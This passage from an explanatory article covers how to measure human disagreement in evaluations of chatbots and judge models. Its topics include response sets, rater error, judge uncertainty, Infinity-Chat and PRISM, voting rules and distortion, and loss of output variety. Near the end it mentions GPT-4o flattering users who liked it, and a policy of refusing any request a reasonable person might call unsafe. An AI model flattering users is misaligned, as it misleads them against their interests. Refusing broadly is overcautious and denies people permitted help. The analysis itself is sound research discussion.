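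lguerdan's guide recommends a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It has a practical advantage with small samples. If a judge answers Yes in all ten runs and even one person answered No, the KL divergence is infinite, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence has a fixed maximum. Neither measure can recover what forced choice discarded. Judge Y would get a perfect score on both.

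### Careless raters can also tick both boxes

A weakness of response sets is that a rater in a hurry can tick every box without reading the item, and the answer will still look like a thoughtful judgment that both ratings are reasonable.

In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that rater error seldom changed which judge had the lowest squared error. According to lguerdan's guide, even noisy response sets, collected quickly, are useful for choosing a judge. But the simulated judges differed from people at random, in ways unrelated to the raters' errors. The researchers show mathematically that the ranking can reverse if the errors push people's ratings towards one of the judges.

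Careless ticking could have that effect. Suppose 30% of raters tick both boxes without reading, and the rest answer as in the example. The share who seem to find Yes reasonable rises from 80% to 86%, and the share for No rises from 60% to 72%.

| | Finds Yes reasonable | Finds No reasonable | Error against careful raters | Error against all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge | 80% | 60% | 0 | 0.018 |
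| Judge that accepts too much | 90% | 80% | 0.050 | 0.008 |

The judge that accepts too much now appears to be better. Collecting more ratings from the same pool of raters wouldn't help, because the share of careless ratings would stay the same.

The developer can test whether a response set is stable by repeating the rating. A few weeks later, the developer shows the same raters the same item, mixed in with other items, and again asks for every reasonable option. If the 40 raters who ticked both boxes were picking at random among only Yes, only No and both, about 13 would tick both again. If 36 do, random clicking is a very unlikely explanation.

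Response sets are important in this test because forced choice can make a careful rater look careless. A rater who finds both Yes and No reasonable but must pick one might choose Yes the first time and No the second, even though their view of the item never changed. Some of the low test-retest reliability in forced-choice data may therefore come from indeterminacy.

But repetition doesn't catch people who always tick everything, because their answers never change. lguerdan's guide recommends attention checks, and these could include items with only one defensible rating, such as an open insult. Raters who mark "not rude" as reasonable for the insult probably aren't reading. Another check is to ask raters for a short reason for each option they tick. Someone who sees two readings of "Good luck with that" can describe both in a sentence. Collecting reasons for every item would be slow and expensive,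 though.

### Does a judge's uncertainty match people's disagreement?

If judge models were uncertain about the same items that people disagree on, developers could find contested items without asking several people about each one. A judge model's uncertainty can be measured from the probabilities it calculates for each possible verdict before writing one, but evaluators usually keep only the most likely verdict.

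Keeping only a judge's most likely verdict discards useful information. If a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of being better on each of 100 prompts, keeping the most likely verdict gives A a win rate of 100%, while averaging the probabilities gives 60%. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average consistently outperformed the most likely verdict.

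But using a judge's probabilities can help even if they don't show which prompts are contested. Suppose people favour one answer 60% of the time on every prompt. Measured against that 60%, a judge that always gives the answer a probability of 1 has a squared error of 0.16, while one that always gives it 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04. The second judge has a lower error because it is less confident by the same amount on every prompt.

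Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. They used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people with emotions such as gratitude, annoyance or amusement. Four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each comment 40 times at several temperatures. The researchers measured the spread of the labels by entropy, which is zero when all the labels are the same and rises as they become more evenly divided.

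The correlation between the models' entropy and people's was only 0.20 to 0.24. Models were slightly more uncertain about comments that divided people, but not nearly enough to identify those comments reliably. The models' labels also differed more from people's on comments that people disagreed about more.

Three to five labels give only a rough measure of how divided people are, which explains some of the weakness. It can't explain all of it, because a much smaller model trained on labelled comments from the same collection reached a correlation of 0.47. That figure is too high if some of the test comments were also in its training data. Statistical adjustments to the four language models' output brought three of them 12 to 14% closer to people's distributions, but still left them well short of the trained model. The best adjustment for those three made the fourth, Qwen3-8B, slightly worse.

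Labelling emotions is a different task from judging which answer is better, and its 28 categories allow many more ways to disagree, so the link could be stronger for preferences. But a judge's answers vary over repeated runs because of random sampling, whereas people disagree because they bring different experiences and tastes to an item. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that judges' ratings were often inconsistent across repeated runs, so a wide spread may just be noise.

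A narrow spread can be misleading too. If a judge with a strong position bias, such as Qwen 3 8B, always picks the first of two answers that people are evenly divided about, the item will look clear. Asking a judge for a response set may be a better way to find contested items, because the judge can then mark both answers as reasonable in a single run. Developers would still need several people's ratings on a sample of items to check whether the judge marks both answers as reasonable when people disagree.

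## Infinity-Chat: when people want different answers

A judge model's uncertainty poorly predicts which items divide people, so researchers who study disagreement have to ask many people about the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 real chatbot requests with no single correct answer, such as a request for a joke about electric vehicles. For 50 of these requests, they collected ratings from 25 people per answer.

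### Twenty-five opinions on each answer

For each request, the researchers sorted answers from many models into 15 clusters and took one from each, so that raters saw distinct answers. People rated 750 answers from 1 to 5 and compared 500 pairs on a five-point scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. Twenty-five people judged each answer and each pair, giving 31,250 judgments in total.

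The entropy of the votes tended to be high, and on some pairs all five options had nearly equal support. Entropy somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. If 13 people call an answer much better and 12 call the same answer slightly better, the entropy is as high as if the 13 and the 12 had preferred opposite answers. But all 2,296 raters had English as their first language and about 85% were American, British or Canadian, so chatbot users worldwide may well disagree more.

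### Are judges worse at rating contested answers?

Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models and two judge models, GPT-4o and the open model Prometheus. The table gives the correlations for all answers and for those with the highest entropy.

| Answers | Reward models | Judge models |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| 120 most contested | 0.292 | 0.287 |
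| 60 most contested | 0.175 | 0.276 |
| 30 most contested | −0.073 | 0.070 |

The researchers conclude that models match people less well where people disagree, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A correlation based on 30 answers has a margin of error of about 0.35, and whether the correlation falls depends on the measure of disagreement. When the researchers ranked answers by the share of raters outside the majority, the reward models' correlation on the top 30 was 0.378, slightly higher than on the full set.

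The correlation also falls partly because the most contested answers have similar average ratings, which are hard for any judge to put in order. If 25 people spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 5, for example, the average has to be 3. If a judge's errors stay the same size but the spread of the human averages halves, a correlation of 0.33 drops to about 0.17.

Another of their tests, which kept only the 40% of answers with the most similar ratings, fits this explanation. With one selection method, the reward models' correlation fell only to 0.300 when answers were selected within each request, which preserved the differences between requests, but to 0.096 when answers were selected from all the requests together.

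The low starting scores seem more important than the drop. Even on the full set, where each average came from 25 ratings, these models predicted people's opinions poorly. GPT-4o, asked a simple question about overall quality, did best at 0.434. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

### Split votes that look like clear wins

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues traced disagreements to length, ambiguous prompts and mistakes, but they also found many that were about presentation or taste. Formatting played a part in 20% of the MultiPref cases and 32% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Taste in creative writing played a part in 14% and 22%, respectively.

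They then tested how reward models score answers that annotators disagree about. One model was trained on averaged HelpSteer2 scores to rate answers from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers in a pair differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training a language model on such scores pushes it towards one side of a disagreement almost as hard as towards an answer that annotators agree on.

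A judge model behaved similarly. On MultiPref, it named a winner on 73% of the pairs where people agreed and 76% of those where they strongly disagreed. Picking the majority's favourite is reasonable if the question is which answer most people prefer, but a win rate then counts a narrow majority the same as a unanimous vote.

Zhang and colleagues instead proposed a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer. An answer that everybody rates 3 and an answer that half rate 1 and half rate 5 have the same mean, but the second has a much larger variance. On MultiPref, this model predicted individual preferences as well as an ordinary one did (66% accuracy for both). Given one strongly divisive pair and one other pair, it ranked the strongly divisive one as more divisive 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. This is still not accurate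 enough to replace asking people.

### How the choice of voters decides the result

Suppose a developer tunes a model to give longer answers. People in group 1 prefer the tuned model 60% of the time, and people in group 2 prefer it 20% of the time. The pooled win rate depends on how many voters come from each group:

pooled win rate = share of group 1 × 60% + share of group 2 × 20%

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled win rate |
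|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 48% |
| 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 56% |

Nobody's opinion changes between the rows, but the tuned model loses in the first and wins in the last. The win rate could therefore rise from one round of tuning to the next just because the developer recruited different people.

If the developer knows that its users are split 70/30, it can weight the two groups' results accordingly and get 48% from any mix of voters, as long as it has enough votes from the smaller group. Two hundred votes from the 90/10 mix include only about 20 from group 2, which gives a margin of error of 18 points on that group's 20%.

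Even the correctly weighted 48% hides the fact that the change makes the model clearly worse for three users in ten.

### How much groups and countries differ

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose their own subjects, were encouraged to include controversial ones, and rated up to four answers to each opening prompt.

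The rankings varied by the voters' region. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B dropped seven places among voters in Asia, Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa, and PaLM 2 dropped four in the United States. Some of this is probably noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced unstable rankings. People in different regions may also have raised different subjects, although the researchers balanced the number of neutral and controversial conversations.

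Their simulation of who gets to choose is more informative. They let small panels of participants pick a favourite model and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the US sample as a whole less well than those chosen by representative panels of 100. Panels of 100 white participants chose models that suited the whole sample better than the representative panels' choices, but suited non-white participants worse. Judged by the average over the whole sample, this would have been an improvement.

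No model was American participants' favourite more than 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everyone. That is very likely true, but the 45% figure doesn't prove it, because the same person may favour different models in different conversations.

Nationality may be a poor way to group people by the answers they prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. Three of the answers typically took different positions on a scale of values, either from traditional to secular or from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. Preferences on these scales varied widely within every country but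 not significantly between countries.

Chance accounts for some of the variation within countries. Each participant saw 20 prompts, and only about seven would have concerned any one scale. With so few, a person who chose at random among the three positions would often land well away from the middle.

The study also placed the answers of 21 models on the two scales. In English, nearly all were secular and favoured self-expression, but only 41% of people's scores fell in that region. The 41% excludes all cases where a participant chose the fourth answer, a Llama model's ordinary reply, so it may understate how many people are content with what models write.

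This uniformity limits what a comparison can show. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want an answer that draws on their faith. If both answers are secular, their vote will show which one they disliked less. When models wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. The figure rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model for four answers representing diverse values.

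They used such varied answers to build Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o in place of human raters, models fine-tuned on ordinary pairs hardly learned a preference for any of the four values, and their win rates against the untuned model stayed close to 50%. Fine-tuning on the varied answers raised the win rates to around 70 to 90%.

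### Pooling preferences is a kind of vote

A developer who fits one score per answer to many people's choices is in effect holding a vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the usual method amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 people rank them B, C, A.

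| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60% |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20% |

B wins, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other one head to head. The result isn't obviously bad here, since nobody ranks B last. But B wins only because C is an option, which is harder to defend. Without C, A wins 60 to 40. A Bradley-Terry ranking has the same weakness when voters have mixed tastes, so adding a weak model to a leaderboard can change which model comes first.

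When a developer compares just two models, a tuned one and its predecessor, the Borda count and a simple majority always give the same winner. But neither properly accounts for how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of information about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Most students don't need this information, although it is very important to the few who do.

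As an invented example, suppose that 80% of students find an answer without the information slightly more useful than one with it (0.6 against 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). For the other 20%, the answer with the information is worth 1 and the answer without it is worth 0. The average usefulness is then 0.60 with the information and 0.48 without it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model each person's choice between answers x and y as

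P(person prefers x to y) = σ(β × (usefulness of x − usefulness of y))

where β measures how reliably people choose what is more useful to them. If β is 10, the first group prefers the answer without the information 73% of the time and the second group almost never does. That answer therefore wins 58% of the votes, although it is less useful on average. If β is 5, the vote is almost exactly tied. Students who barely care then choose nearly at random, while those who need the information still choose it reliably, so inconsistent votes contain some information about how strongly people feel.

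Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average usefulness divided by the average usefulness a method delivers. In the example with β at 10, it is 0.60 / 0.48, or 1.25. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, however many people vote. For standard preference tuning, the worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large. With β at 10, these limits are roughly 5 and 10.

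The gap widens when developers also keep the tuned model close to the original, as they usually do. The worst case for standard tuning then grows exponentially with β, and it can be unlimited if the two answers in each pair aren't sampled independently. A method called Nash learning still has a worst case of about β/2. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. In the three-way election, that means always giving answer A.

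These limits all describe a worst-case population, and typical losses could be far smaller. Still, they are a reason to ask people how strongly they prefer an answer, as MultiPref and Infinity-Chat do, although two people with equally strong preferences may choose different labels, such as "much better" and "slightly better".

### Variety is invisible in a side-by-side comparison

Suppose 50% of users like funny birthday poems best, 30% sentimental ones and 20% solemn ones. The old model writes the three kinds in those proportions, and the tuned model writes only funny ones. Users compare one poem from each model and pick the one that is their favourite kind, or declare a tie if both or neither are. The tuned model's win rate is then 56%, counting each tie as half a win, but half the users can no longer get the kind of poem they like best, however often they ask.

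Jiang and colleagues argue that models already repeat themselves a lot. They had each model answer each request 50 times and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity was above 0.8. In their best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers mainly described it as a river or a weaver.

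Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this proves. Two answers to the same request that express different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they share a subject and a format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but less than the raw scores suggest.

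We also don't know how varied people's answers would be. The river is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

They also counted ideas directly in their own sample of newer models. There, 80.5% of metaphors for time mentioned a river and only 13.6% mentioned a weaver, with a long tail of rarer images. Telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés greatly increased the measured variety of wording and meaning. Across 12 subjects, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A similarity score alone can therefore overstate how many new ideas a change has produced.

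A developer can check whether tuning has reduced variety, even without a human baseline, by sampling 50 answers to each prompt from the old and new models and comparing how often the most common idea appears. The developer also has to measure quality, because nonsensical answers could be very varied too.

### What to report besides the pooled win rate

Measuring how divided people are starts with collecting several ratings per prompt. If people are split 60 to 40, three raters will all agree 28% of the time, and five will all agree 9% of the time. Even 25 raters leave a margin of error of about 19 points on the 60%. With a fixed budget, repeated ratings make the overall win rate less precise, so a sensible compromise is to collect ten or more ratings on a random subset of prompts and report how many had lopsided votes and how many were close.

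Reporting the split shows that people disagree, but not who is losing out. Of these remedies, only win rates by group would show that directly, by revealing the 60% and 20% in the example. Choosing the groups is difficult. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found more variation within countries than between them, so grouping people by their tastes may work better than grouping them by country. Half of Community Alignment's annotators made at least 67 comparisons each, which is enough to identify, for example, those who usually choose the longer answer. The developer should identify the groups from one set of comparisons and calculate their win rates from another. Otherwise, the win rates will differ partly because of how the groups were chosen.

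A more ambitious approach is to ask users what they want and have a judge model compare answers by each user's own criteria. This could serve people who belong to no obvious group, but people don't always know in advance what will matter to them. In PRISM, the importance participants gave to qualities such as creativity beforehand was only weakly related to the importance they gave those qualities when explaining an actual choice. The reasons people write for particular comparisons may be a better source of criteria, and Community Alignment has them for 44% of its data. A developer can test either source by checking whether the judge predicts a user's later choices better with the criteria than without them.

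### One number, and whose preferences belong in it

There is still a good case for publishing a single win rate. A developer often has to choose one default model for everybody, which requires weighing people's preferences against one another. A pooled win rate for a stated population at least makes the weighting explicit. It is also harder to manipulate than a long list of results. If a tuned model is no better or worse for any of 20 independent groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, which the developer could advertise.

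Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting general benchmarks to prompts on which people largely agree. Like a rubric without its contested criteria, such a benchmark leaves out much of what matters. A developer who follows this advice should report results on divisive prompts separately instead of discarding them.

Some preferences arguably shouldn't count at all, even if a majority holds them. Kirk and colleagues question whether feedback is legitimate when it goes against the interests of others, or against people's own interests because they are short-sighted or lack information. The users who liked GPT-4o's flattery, for example, gave feedback against their own interests. If 90% of voters enjoyed a joke because it humiliated the other 10%, its high win rate would accurately measure voters' taste, but it would be a bad reason to train a model to tell more such jokes.

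This affects how evaluations score refusals. WildBench is a benchmark that uses a model to judge answers. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 WildBench prompts that their reward model rated most divisive. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. A developer whose policy is to refuse whenever a reasonable person might consider a request unsafe would lose all 21 comparisons for following it.

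If a developer can overrule voters, it can dismiss any result it dislikes as illegitimate. To guard against this, it can publish its limits on safety, accuracy and the treatment of minorities before collecting votes, and test separately whether the model stays within them. Within those limits, a majority doesn't need to justify wanting shorter emails or funnier poems.
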